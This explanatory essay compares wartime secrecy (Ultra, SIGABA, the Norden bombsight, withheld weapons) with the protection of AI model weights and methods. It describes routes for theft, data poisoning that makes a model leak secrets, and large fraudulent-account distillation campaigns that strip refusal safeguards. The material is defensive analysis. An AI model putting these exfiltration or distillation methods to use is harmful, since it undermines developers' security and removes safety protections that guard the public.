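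The rules also limited what a commander could do with the information. He could not attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed unless aircraft or ground troops had also gone to look for it. An enemy who saw a reconnaissance plane before the bombers came could attribute the attack to the plane. Orders to lower units could not include the exact time or place of an enemy operation, in case the enemy captured the orders. A momentary tactical advantage was "not sufficient ground" for putting the source at risk.

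*Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources* (1943), from General Eisenhower's Allied Force Headquarters in the Mediterranean, had already given officers examples of how to disguise information. It dealt with simpler radio messages picked up near the front, but the method was similar.

| What the intercepted message revealed | What to tell the troops |
|---|---|
| An enemy unit had postponed its attack by two hours | Reconnaissance shows a large enemy concentration, so prepare for an attack within three hours |
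| An enemy unit would withdraw from a hill at dusk | Stay in close contact with the enemy on the hill, and attack if he shows signs of leaving |
| Parts of two armoured divisions were working together | Photographs show more tanks than estimated, probably nearer 70 than 50 |

Disguising the information made it less precise. In the first example, headquarters knew when the attack would come, but the troops learned only that it might come within three hours. A disguise could also stop working. Officers used to credit intercepts to a "reliable source". Headquarters banned the phrase after realising that the enemy knew what it meant.

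Much of Ultra's value came from uses that the enemy was unlikely to notice. For example, Allied staff could often trace a German air unit to a small area by taking bearings on its radio signals, but if the area had several airfields, they could seldom tell which one the unit was using. An officer who had read Ultra knew which airfield it was and could make sure the staff's published "guess" was correct. Several officers who handled Ultra at American headquarters thought this guidance was more useful than the targets Ultra supplied directly.

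Commanders could sometimes act on Ultra without a cover story. USCIB describes a period when Allied aircraft were attacking towns and villages a dozen miles behind the front every day. If Ultra showed that a German division was assembling in a particular village, planners could add that village to the list of targets. In Axelrod's terms, the secret had greater stealth in this case because one more attack would not stand out.

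### Did the Allies sacrifice convoys?

Hatch, a historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), writes that after the mathematician Alan Turing and his colleagues broke the German navy's Enigma cipher, the military sent the decrypted messages to selected commanders, who had to devise a cover plan before acting on them. *Two Cryptologic Nights at the Cinema* (Hatch, 2015) rejects the account in the 2014 film *The Imitation Game*, in which Turing and his colleagues let submarines attack a convoy so that Germany will not suspect that its cipher has been broken, then calculate which messages the armed forces may see, and so who will live or die.

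Britain used the decrypts to steer convoys away from German submarines. In the four months to the end of June 1941, submarines sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Britain then began reading the naval Enigma with little delay, and the average for the rest of the year fell to 120,000 tons. These figures come from *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), a lecture by Harry Hinsley, who worked at the British codebreaking centre and later became the official historian of British intelligence. Hinsley also cites a calculation that the decrypts saved about 350 ships, though the number is uncertain because Germany also moved 21 submarines to the Mediterranean during those months.

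Changing a convoy's route was also a discreet way to use a secret. A submarine captain who found no convoy learned very little, since most of the Atlantic was empty. Attacking submarines was more likely to expose the secret, so the US Navy gave its commanders at sea the submarines' positions as estimates supposedly based on radio bearings. According to USCIB, the Germans concluded that the Allies had a new long-range detection device.

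Convoys still suffered terrible losses, which Hinsley attributes to two causes unrelated to protecting Ultra. In the autumn of 1942 the submarines were using a new Enigma key that Britain could not read until December, and by March 1943 there were so many submarines in the Atlantic that convoys could no longer go round them.

Hatch goes further and writes that "no one's life was sacrificed" to protect Ultra, which is harder to establish. He also says that commanders ordered unnecessary reconnaissance to mislead the Germans, and some of those flights and patrols must have been dangerous. The rules told commanders to give up an attack if they could not arrange reconnaissance first, and an enemy who escaped for that reason could have killed Allied soldiers later. These deaths are inferred from the rules, and nobody has counted them. Still, passing up some attacks is very different from knowingly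 leaving a convoy to be sunk.

### What secrecy about Ultra cost

Early in the war, Britain passed off its best decrypts as reports from secret agents. Some officials who had not been told the truth guessed it, and sometimes used the information carelessly because nobody had given them the rules for handling it. Others took the reports for the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels" and threw them away, so the cover story protected the source partly by making the information less believable.

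The United States had a worse experience with Magic, its name for decrypted Japanese messages. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, so few people could see Magic that many policymakers in Washington knew nothing of its contents. A congressional committee later complained that officials had valued the secret of the broken codes above the information in the messages, and thought careful paraphrasing would have protected the source well enough. The committee was writing with hindsight, and its criticism does not show that wider circulation would have prevented the surprise. But the US Army and Navy changed their rules soon after the attack, and by May 1943 these were almost the same as Britain's.

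French units fighting under American command never received Ultra, though on a few urgent occasions American officers gave them the substance and invented a source for it. The French First Army thought that the Germans facing it had four times its strength. American estimates put the figure at about a quarter, but the Americans could not explain their confidence. The French protested for about six months before they began to trust the estimates. USCIB judges that the French were not particularly handicapped, because Americans who had read Ultra were directing their operations.

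Secrecy also caused delay because it kept codebreaking concentrated in Britain. In July 1942, the authorities made a rare exception and let staff in Cairo decrypt one valuable key so that the armies in Egypt would get the results sooner.

The restrictions worked by the most important test. Germany kept using its ciphers despite several inquiries into their security and a warning from Italy that the Allies might be reading them. In a Cambridge talk, Hinsley (1993) called the rules "pretty effective", but he thought Germany stayed ignorant mainly because its experts did not imagine how sophisticated the Allied methods and machines had become. The same rules might have failed against an opponent less confident in its ciphers.

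### Guarding the machine

Headquarters could send Ultra by radio only in a few approved cipher systems. One of them used SIGABA, an American cipher machine, so losing a SIGABA could have endangered Ultra as well as American plans. SIGABA enciphered letters with a row of five rotors, much as Enigma did, but ten more rotors controlled which of the five turned after each letter, making the pattern far harder to work out. The United States kept SIGABA in American hands and, according to Crypto Museum, used a modified version called the Combined Cipher Machine for messages between allies.

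American forces had more than 5,000 SIGABA cipher machines in use by 1943, so guarding all of them was difficult. In February 1945, thieves in Colmar, in eastern France, stole a US Army truck carrying a SIGABA and its secret documents, locked in safes. According to NSA's *The Colmar Incident*, the theft caused alarm because the Allies had used SIGABA to encipher all their plans for the spring assault on Germany and the arrangements for President Roosevelt's trip to Yalta.

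The Army had to act as if the Germans had the machine. According to a wartime message released by the NSA, commanders suspended all the affected cipher systems in the theatre and mostly used couriers and secure landlines instead. The safes had protected the secret, but nobody could be sure of that for weeks. In March, searchers found them unopened in rivers and streams, where someone had dumped them. The thieves had wanted the truck and did not know what was in it, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cryptologic Bytes* (2025).

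NSA's *A CBI SIGABA Near-Miss* (2018) finds no credible evidence that any country broke SIGABA during the war. After the war, American cryptographers worried that knowledge of how the machine worked might gradually spread, and that foreign codebreakers might eventually make progress by collecting enough enciphered messages. Guarding the machine could not stop anyone from collecting radio messages, so the Army and Navy began work on replacements.

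### Destroying equipment before capture

Bombers carried secret equipment over enemy territory, where nobody could guard it after a crash. American crews therefore had instructions to destroy the Norden bombsight, a device that calculated when to release the bombs. According to Untold Valor (2009), a blog on wartime aviation, 45,000 bombardiers trained on the sight, and all of them promised in writing to protect it with their lives and to destroy it if they had to abandon the aircraft. Between flights, crews visiting Wright Field in Ohio locked part of the sight in a vault that the National Museum of the USAF now displays. The Norwalk Historical Society's *A Legendary Military Secret* mentions, only as hearsay, that the sight carried explosives.

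A bombardier could keep his promise to destroy the bombsight only if he was alive and unhurt and had time to do it before he jumped. Explosives depend less on the crew, but they do not work on everything, as British engineers found with the magnetron.

The crews' precautions also came too late. Before the United States entered the war, Hermann Lang, an inspector at the company that made the Norden, had given German intelligence drawings that revealed most of the secret.

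The Norden bombsight may not have been worth the trouble of keeping it secret. Its supporters boasted that it could put a bomb in a pickle barrel from 20,000 feet, but in the October 1943 raid on the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, only one bomb in ten landed within 500 feet of its target, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*. Secrecy can help keep such a reputation alive because fewer people can check the claims.

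### Refusing to export the F-22

A government that sells a weapon to an ally must rely on the ally to guard it and to remain friendly. The United States sold F-14 fighters to Iran in the 1970s, and after the 1979 revolution they belonged to a hostile government. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette* illustrates how fighter exports can go wrong with a picture of an Iranian F-14.

From 1998, Congress forbade the government to spend money on approving a sale of the F-22, a stealth fighter, to any foreign country. The ban, known as the Obey amendment after David Obey, the congressman who proposed it, was meant to keep the technology from hostile countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Veto Threat Spurs F-22 Cuts*. Australia, Japan and Israel all showed interest in buying the aircraft. The House of Representatives tried to repeal the ban in its defence spending bill for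 2007, but opponents of repeal won in negotiations with the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

The ban also had drawbacks for the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009) lists benefits that a sale might have brought, including work for American industry, a stronger defence of Japan, and forces that could operate together more easily. Representative Neil Abercrombie said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Export F-22 Still Open* that foreign orders might also have lowered the price of each aircraft, though he doubted that the buyers were still certain.

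By 2009, repealing the law would not have been enough to export the F-22. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the US Air Force, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan* that the F-22, unlike the later F-35, had not been designed for export. Building a version that the United States was willing to release, even to Japan, would have been very expensive, and the production line might have closed first. Japan chose the F-35 instead in 2011. An owner who may later want to share a technology therefore has reason to decide early which parts it would remove.

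Because the United States banned exports of the F-22, no ally had one to lose, and we can't know whether Japan or Australia would have let the technology leak. The ban also didn't protect data on computers in the United States, and Su Bin's conspiracy to steal military aircraft data included files on the F-22.

### Removing parts from weapons for Ukraine

The US Army's own Abrams tanks have classified armour that contains depleted uranium, a very dense metal. The United States does not readily export this armour even to major allies, according to The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tanks In U.S. Inventory Have Armor Too Secret To Send*. When President Biden promised Ukraine 31 Abrams in January 2023, the Army could not simply send tanks from its stocks.

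The United States first planned to build new Abrams tanks for Ukraine in an export version, which Militarnyi's *The first Abrams in battle in Ukraine* says only one American factory could do. In March officials decided to send older Army tanks instead, so that they would arrive by the autumn. These also needed changes to meet export standards, according to Janes' *US backtracks on M1A2 tanks, sending older variant to Ukraine*. Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter, reports that contractors opened the turrets and replaced the uranium with tungsten. Some of the delay came from ordinary repairs, so it is unclear how much the secret armour added to it.

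It is also unclear whether the missing armour cost Ukrainian lives. A Ukrainian tank soldier told Trench Art that his brigade might use the tanks differently if they had better protection against explosive drones. But his crew wanted reactive armour for the turret, which uses blocks that explode outwards to weaken an incoming warhead. The secret uranium armour instead mainly strengthens the front of a tank against shells, while drones often attack from above.

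Russia did capture an Abrams, which it displayed in Moscow in the spring of 2024. If the contractors had removed the uranium armour properly, Russian engineers would have found none in the tank.

DW reports that the United States also sent Ukraine howitzers without GPS and limited rocket launchers to short-range use, but that observers attributed these restrictions to a wish to avoid a confrontation with Russia. A launcher that cannot fire long-range missiles is less useful for striking deep inside Russia, but it might also reveal less if Russian troops captured it. The modification alone does not show which concern mattered more.

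### Keeping the Su-57 out of Ukrainian airspace

Russia appears to have limited where it flies its newest fighter, the Su-57. On 9 January 2023, British defence intelligence assessed that Russia had "almost certainly" used Su-57s against Ukraine since at least June 2022. It thought they had "likely" stayed over Russian territory and fired long-range missiles from there, Business Insider reported.

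*Russia using new Su-57 jets against Ukraine* (UK Defence Journal, 2023) reprints the British explanation that Russia was "highly likely" trying to avoid three consequences of losing an Su-57 over Ukraine: damage to its reputation, fewer export sales and the compromise of sensitive technology. Only the last concerns secrecy. The explanation is a judgement about Russian motives, and the published text cites no Russian order or official.

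Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British research institute RUSI, agreed that Western countries would want to study the wreckage, particularly the Su-57's unusual arrangement of radars. But he told the South China Morning Post that a crash would be embarrassing because it would show that the aircraft's stealth was not very effective. In RUSI's *Ukraine's smart air defense threatens one of Russia's most advanced jets* (2023), he said that Russia was not confident its jets could evade Ukrainian air defences. A commander who doubted this would keep the Su-57 out of Ukrainian airspace even if it contained nothing secret, so its absence is weak evidence of a policy to protect technology.

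Because the Su-57 stayed over Russia, it had to launch its weapons from far away, which limited what it could do. The aircraft was still not safe there. In June 2024, a Ukrainian attack damaged one at its base, and RUSI's *Damaged Su-57 Emphasises the Vulnerability of Russian Airbases Near Ukraine* treats the attack as a sign of how exposed such bases were. But Ukraine could not examine the damaged aircraft because it was still in Russia.

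## How does where an AI model runs affect theft of its weights?

Where an AI model runs affects the risk of theft because location determines who runs the computers and which government has power over them. But location protects weights less than it protects an aircraft like the Su-57, whose secrets Russia could protect by keeping it over Russia. A thief can copy weights over a network without coming near the building, and the company may not notice because it still has the original.

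### Why serving users exposes the weights

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and computing each token uses a large share of the weights. A company can keep the weights encrypted on disk, but calculating with encrypted numbers is far too slow for large models, so the machines that serve users have to decrypt them. The company spreads each working copy over several chips and runs many copies if it has many users.

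An extra copy of a model's weights adds more risk at a new site or with a new operator than it does alongside existing copies. Ten copies in one data hall, with the same staff and software, are exposed to much the same thieves as one copy. A second site adds doors and network equipment that thieves could get through, and a second operator adds administrators whom the developer did not hire.

Suppose each site has a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year, independently of the others. With five sites, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6 per cent, and with 20 it is 33 per cent. If one of the five sites is careless and has a 20 per cent chance, the total for the five rises to 26 per cent. Real sites often share software, so one flaw could expose all of them, and calculations that assume independence would be wrong. But a thief needs only one copy and can look for the weakest site,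 so good average security gives little assurance that the weights are safe.

Serving customers also requires a connection to the outside. In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND noted that customers expect to reach a model online at any time, which limits how far a commercial developer can isolate it. But most uses do not require anyone to read the weights file, so a developer can build an interface that accepts and returns text but has no command for copying the file.

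The file's size also makes theft over a network slow. Suppose a site sends out ten million answers a day at 3 kilobytes each, or 30 gigabytes. A 2-terabyte set of weights equals 67 days of that traffic. If the company capped outgoing data at 10 per cent above normal, a thief using only the spare capacity would need almost two years, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights. A cap is harder to set on research computers, which often move large files, and it doesn't stop a thief who carries out a disk.

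### Five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 report identified 38 attack vectors, or routes to a model's weights, and sorted them into nine categories. The categories cover software and passwords as well as bribery, break-ins and tampering with suppliers' products. The report also divided attackers into five classes by the resources they could put into a single operation. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, uses the same classes.

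| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with some expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups and industrial spies |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
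| 5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

The third class also includes a company's own staff. A disgruntled researcher has much less money than a criminal group but already has insider access, and RAND thought that stopping either would take about the same investment.

Each of RAND's five security levels matches a class of attacker, so a system at level 3 should probably stop attackers in the third class. RAND was more cautious about level 5, saying that someone could "plausibly" claim such a system is protected against most operations by the fifth class.

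The framework depends heavily on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It usually included a route only if it could find a real attack that had used it, but it accepted a few because several experts said secret cases existed. The scores for how easily each class of attacker could use each route are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes.

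In 2024 RAND judged that developers could not yet secure an internet-connected model against the fifth class. The 2026 study partly updates that judgment, because each of its levels for protecting insights includes the measures the 2024 report set for protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already have many of the measures for levels 1 and 2, and could probably start on level 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works, and some of their measures might be impossible without a government's help.

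Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not inspect any company's defences, so their evidence supports only "might already". But if level 5 still needs government help, a model on the public internet is probably not safe from a major state that makes stealing it a priority. Even level 4, which Google recommends for a model that could automate its AI research, may be more than a company can reach alone.

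### Owned, rented and foreign data centres

A developer that owns its data centre can decide who enters it and which software runs there. But it still has to buy chips and network equipment from other companies, and a spy could tamper with them before delivery. The developer may also be bad at guarding the building.

In a rented data centre, the cloud company controls physical access and the underlying machines. Some of its administrators may be able to reach the memory that holds the weights, and a flaw in its systems could expose many customers at once. Anthropic's models, for example, run in data centres that belong to Amazon and Google. These companies have been protecting other people's data for much longer than any AI start-up has existed, so a developer that moves from a rented site to a new one of its own could end up less secure.

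Putting weights in another country adds the risk that its government will demand access or seize the site. RAND's list of ways weights could be stolen includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. A friendly government can also fall, as Iran's did after the United States sold it F-14s. This risk varies a lot between countries, and a well-run site in a close ally could be safer than a poorly run one at home.

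Serving foreign customers rarely requires a foreign data centre. Light in an optical fibre covers 10,000 kilometres in about 50 milliseconds, so a round trip to a data centre that far away would take about a tenth of a second. A model often takes several seconds to write an answer, so few people would notice the delay. Developers have other reasons to build abroad, such as cheap electricity, foreign investment and laws that require customers' data to stay in their country. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 and other partners. A developer with a foreign data centre could still keep its newest weights at home and run older models abroad.

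### The copy of o3 at Los Alamos

Some customers want a model on computers that have no connection to the internet. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Researchers there and at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, can use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Remote access would have meant sending nuclear secrets to OpenAI's servers.

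OpenAI therefore had to hand over a copy of the weights. Its representatives brought them to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Vox says Venado moved to the secure network in August, while the laboratory says only that the move happened earlier in the year. If Vox is right, the weights were on the machine for about three months before the move.

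Nobody can log in to an isolated network from abroad and download the weights. But isolation has failed before, when Stuxnet reached the centrifuges at Natanz even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. Stealing weights from such a network would be harder than sabotaging it, because the thief has to get terabytes out as well as a small program in. The easiest method might be to carry the weights out on disks, which is also how they came in, so security depends heavily on the people who work there. A laboratory that already guards nuclear weapons data is probably better at preventing this kind of theft than most commercial customers would be.

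Vox reports that moving Venado to the isolated, secure network cut off some scientific projects. That was one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret science.

An isolated copy also goes out of date unless someone brings a new one. In its announcement, Los Alamos called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. An older model is less useful both to the laboratory and to a thief.

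### Models on devices in the field

A drone or vehicle that must work without a radio link has to carry its model. If it crashes in enemy territory, the enemy gets the weights along with the wreckage, much as German engineers would have got the proximity fuze from a dud shell. The developer can encrypt the weights, but the device must be able to decrypt them to run the model, and enemy engineers can study the device for as long as they like.

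Frontier models are too large to run on most devices, so the models at risk there are usually smaller ones. Some of these already have public weights. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Open Weights and Open Gates* announced models that anyone could download and run on a computer or phone. RAND points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding particular copies has no value.

A small model can still be sensitive if a military has trained it on secret data, for instance to recognise targets. An enemy that obtained such a model might have little interest in copying it, but could privately test camouflage against it thousands of times until it found a design that the model failed to detect.

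### Unlocking weights only on approved hardware

Confidential computing offers some protection on machines the developer does not control. The processor keeps a program and its data in a protected part of memory and encrypts them with keys held inside the chip, so the machine's operator should not be able to read them. The chip can also produce a signed report identifying the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. The developer can send the weights encrypted and supply the key only after checking this report.

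In September 2026 a company called OPAQUE released an open standard for doing this with AI models, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains how a program obtains the key:

1. The program asks a server, called a key broker, for a challenge that it can use only once. This stops an attacker from replaying an old report.
2. The processor, and the graphics chip if the developer requires it, signs a report that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary key for receiving the secret.
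3. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and recent and that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them. It also checks that the software and hardware meet the developer's conditions.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that running program can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The developer can withdraw access later if conditions change. Withdrawal helps only while the protection still works, because the developer could not recover weights that someone had already extracted.

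OPAQUE's public demonstration tests much less than this. It runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary process on one computer, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder instead of a real key. The accompanying test suite has 91 checks, none of which verifies a graphics chip's signature. Passing them shows that the code follows the standard's logic, but not whether a particular machine is secure. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI, and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That is better evidence that the method works on real equipment, but it does not show that it would withstand an attack.

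Pogorelec identifies a more basic limit. An attacker who has extracted a signing key from a chip can put valid signatures on false reports, and the broker cannot tell them from real ones. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this kind, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. Confidential computing is therefore a more convincing protection against a curious cloud administrator than against a government that has the machine in its own laboratory. It also does not protect against the developer's own staff if they can change the conditions for releasing the key.

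### Export rules based on location

Governments can also restrict where companies put weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It made exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 close allies. On 13 May, two days before companies were due to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

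China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict placing certain models on computers overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs. It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

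Both governments treated giving someone a model as more serious than using it to answer their questions, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft. A rule against foreign use has a different purpose. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026.

The country where a model's weights are stored is only a rough guide to how secure they are. An export rule can stop a company from putting weights in a country where the government might seize them, but it does not make the company's servers at home any harder to break into. If a rule leads a developer to move weights from a secure foreign site to a hurriedly built domestic one, the weights could end up less safe.

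### Theft of models that the public cannot use

If a company withholds a model from the public, thieves can't use a public interface to attack it, and the company may be able to run fewer copies at fewer sites. But the weights still exist. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers save intermediate versions in case a machine fails. Researchers then test the finished model, adjust it and use it in their own work. A thief could take any of these copies before the company announces the model.

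Internal use can also require more access than public use. A customer needs only the model's answers, but a researcher retraining a model needs a program that can read and change the weights. The company can restrict that program to guarded machines and require a second person to approve any copying. If it instead lets researchers move the weights wherever is convenient, an internal model could be easier to steal than a public one.

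In Axelrod's terms, an internal model's persistence is below 1 because someone may steal it even if the company never releases it. Suppose the chance of theft in a year is 8 per cent for an internal model and 10 per cent for the same model with a public interface. Keeping the model internal prevents only 2 of those 10 percentage points. Better security on the research computers might reduce the other 8 without denying anyone access to the model.

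Withholding a model protects it more if the company also keeps its existence secret, since a spy agency is less likely to spend $10 million on a target it hasn't heard of. Secrecy is weak protection when hundreds of employees use the model every day. If the model is good enough to speed up the company's own research, it may be worth more to a rival than anything the company sells.

### Why ideas are harder to guard

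Securing the weights does little to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how used to build the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways a rival could obtain these insights, adding six to the 38 in the earlier report. Five of the six rely on what people say or display: questions asked in friendly conversation, information from former employees, a glance at someone's screen, and surveillance inside and outside the workplace. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets.

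These routes matter less for weights because nobody can memorize a terabyte of numbers and repeat them in conversation. The same method usually exists in code, in documents and in people's heads, so a company that secures one of these has not secured the others.

The list draws on a May 2025 workshop with 20 specialists. The specialists considered leaks through people the most serious threat and thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit some of these leaks. With so few participants, the ratings are better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how often leaks occur.

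Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of better methods with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run for one model. But that figure left out earlier research, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek's success shows how much good methods can save a company that already has many computers.

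The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person sees only what their job requires. A group of 100 researchers who can all talk freely has 4,950 possible pairs, but splitting them into ten sealed teams of ten leaves only 450. A spy in one team then learns roughly a tenth of the secrets, but the company loses more than 90 per cent of the pairs in which one researcher might have solved another's problem. Teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments. The American officials who restricted access to Magic before Pearl Harbor had a similar difficulty, since people who might have used the information did not know it existed.

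Internal AI tools can undo these divisions. A coding assistant with access to the whole company's code may reveal one team's method to someone on another team who asks an innocent question. Limiting the assistant to one team's files would prevent this but make it less helpful.

Higher levels of protection place a greater burden on staff. At level 3, a company would classify its information, divide its networks and watch for insider threats. Staff would notice these measures but could probably tolerate them. At levels 4 and 5, researchers might work in sealed rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, undergo government-style background checks and accept limits on their travel and communications. Some would probably leave for a competitor with fewer rules, taking what they know with them.

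A company does not have to protect its weights and its insights equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. That could also suit a company whose techniques will soon be outdated.

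## What can a rival learn from a model it can only query?

Remote access keeps a model's weights on the company's servers, but a rival with an account can still train its own model on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. Capping outgoing data does little to prevent this because any cap must still let through the answers the company sells.

Companies also distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, which is uncontroversial. The dispute in 2026 is over claims by American companies that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to distil American models without permission.

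### From answers to a second model

Researchers call the model being queried the teacher and the model that learns from its answers the student. A rival picks the skills it wants, such as fixing software bugs, and writes thousands of prompts that call for them. It sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. This filtering is easy to automate for software, since a program can run each answer and keep only those that pass a test.

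Next, a training program goes through the saved answers one token at a time. It looks up the probability, p, that the student gave to the teacher's next token and computes a penalty of −ln p. The penalty is 1.61 if p is 0.2 and 0.22 if p is 0.8. The program then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the penalty. After millions of these adjustments, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

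A company that distils its own model can train the new model on both the original's text and the probabilities the original gave to tokens it did not choose. Outsiders usually see only the text, so they learn less from each answer.

The rival can also use the teacher to grade the student's work in reinforcement learning, where the student tries a task many times and training makes its better attempts more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that had its model Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and links the accounts to the Chinese firm DeepSeek. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it may overtake the teacher at some tasks.

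### What the student gains

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a test of distillation in which it trained a mid-sized open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced by its own much larger model, R1. The trained model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, the model solved only 47 per cent.

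Far fewer examples can be enough. Also in early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained a version of the same Alibaba model on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score in the same competition rose from 8 to 15 out of 30 problems. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model had presumably learned most of it already, and the new training mainly taught it to work through a problem at length. A weaker model would probably have gained less.

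Both experiments used the teacher's reasoning, the working a model writes before its final answer. Many companies now hide this or show only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defences, describes a test of how much hiding the reasoning helps. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. With summaries instead, the student scored 71.8 per cent, which is 8.6 points lower but still the score of a capable programmer. The comparison doesn't show how well the student would have done without any help from Claude.

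Distillation does not give the rival the teacher's weights or the methods that produced them, so the rival has to query the teacher again whenever it wants to catch up. The student also improves mainly on the kinds of question the rival asked.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons or attack computers. This is plausible, because a model trained only on Claude's answers to programming questions would have little chance to learn when to refuse, and the rival can discard any refusals it collects.

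### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives further figures that Anthropic published in September.

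| Company | Disclosed in 2026 | Exchanges, more than | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | not given |
| Moonshot AI | February | 3.4 million | not given |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | not given |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | September | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | September | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
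| Z.AI (Zhipu) | September | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | September | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding its figures together would count some exchanges twice.

The campaign described in the June letter averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. Many honest programmers use Claude more than that, so Anthropic could recognise such a campaign only by comparing accounts. In the February cases, Anthropic found similar prompts sent tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some of the accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

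Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. A distiller can start copying an improved model within a day of its release, whereas German engineers had to wait for another bomber to crash before they could study an improved British radar.

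Some of the exchanges may have had a purpose besides distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot silently passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. If so, Moonshot was reselling Claude under another name, though it could also have kept the answers for training. The number of exchanges is therefore only a rough guide to how much a company distilled.

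To identify the companies, Anthropic compared internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. This is fairly good evidence of who sent the requests, but Anthropic could not see what happened to the answers. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export controls it has long supported. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that nobody has independently verified the counts.

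### Five weeks from Fable 5 to Kimi K3

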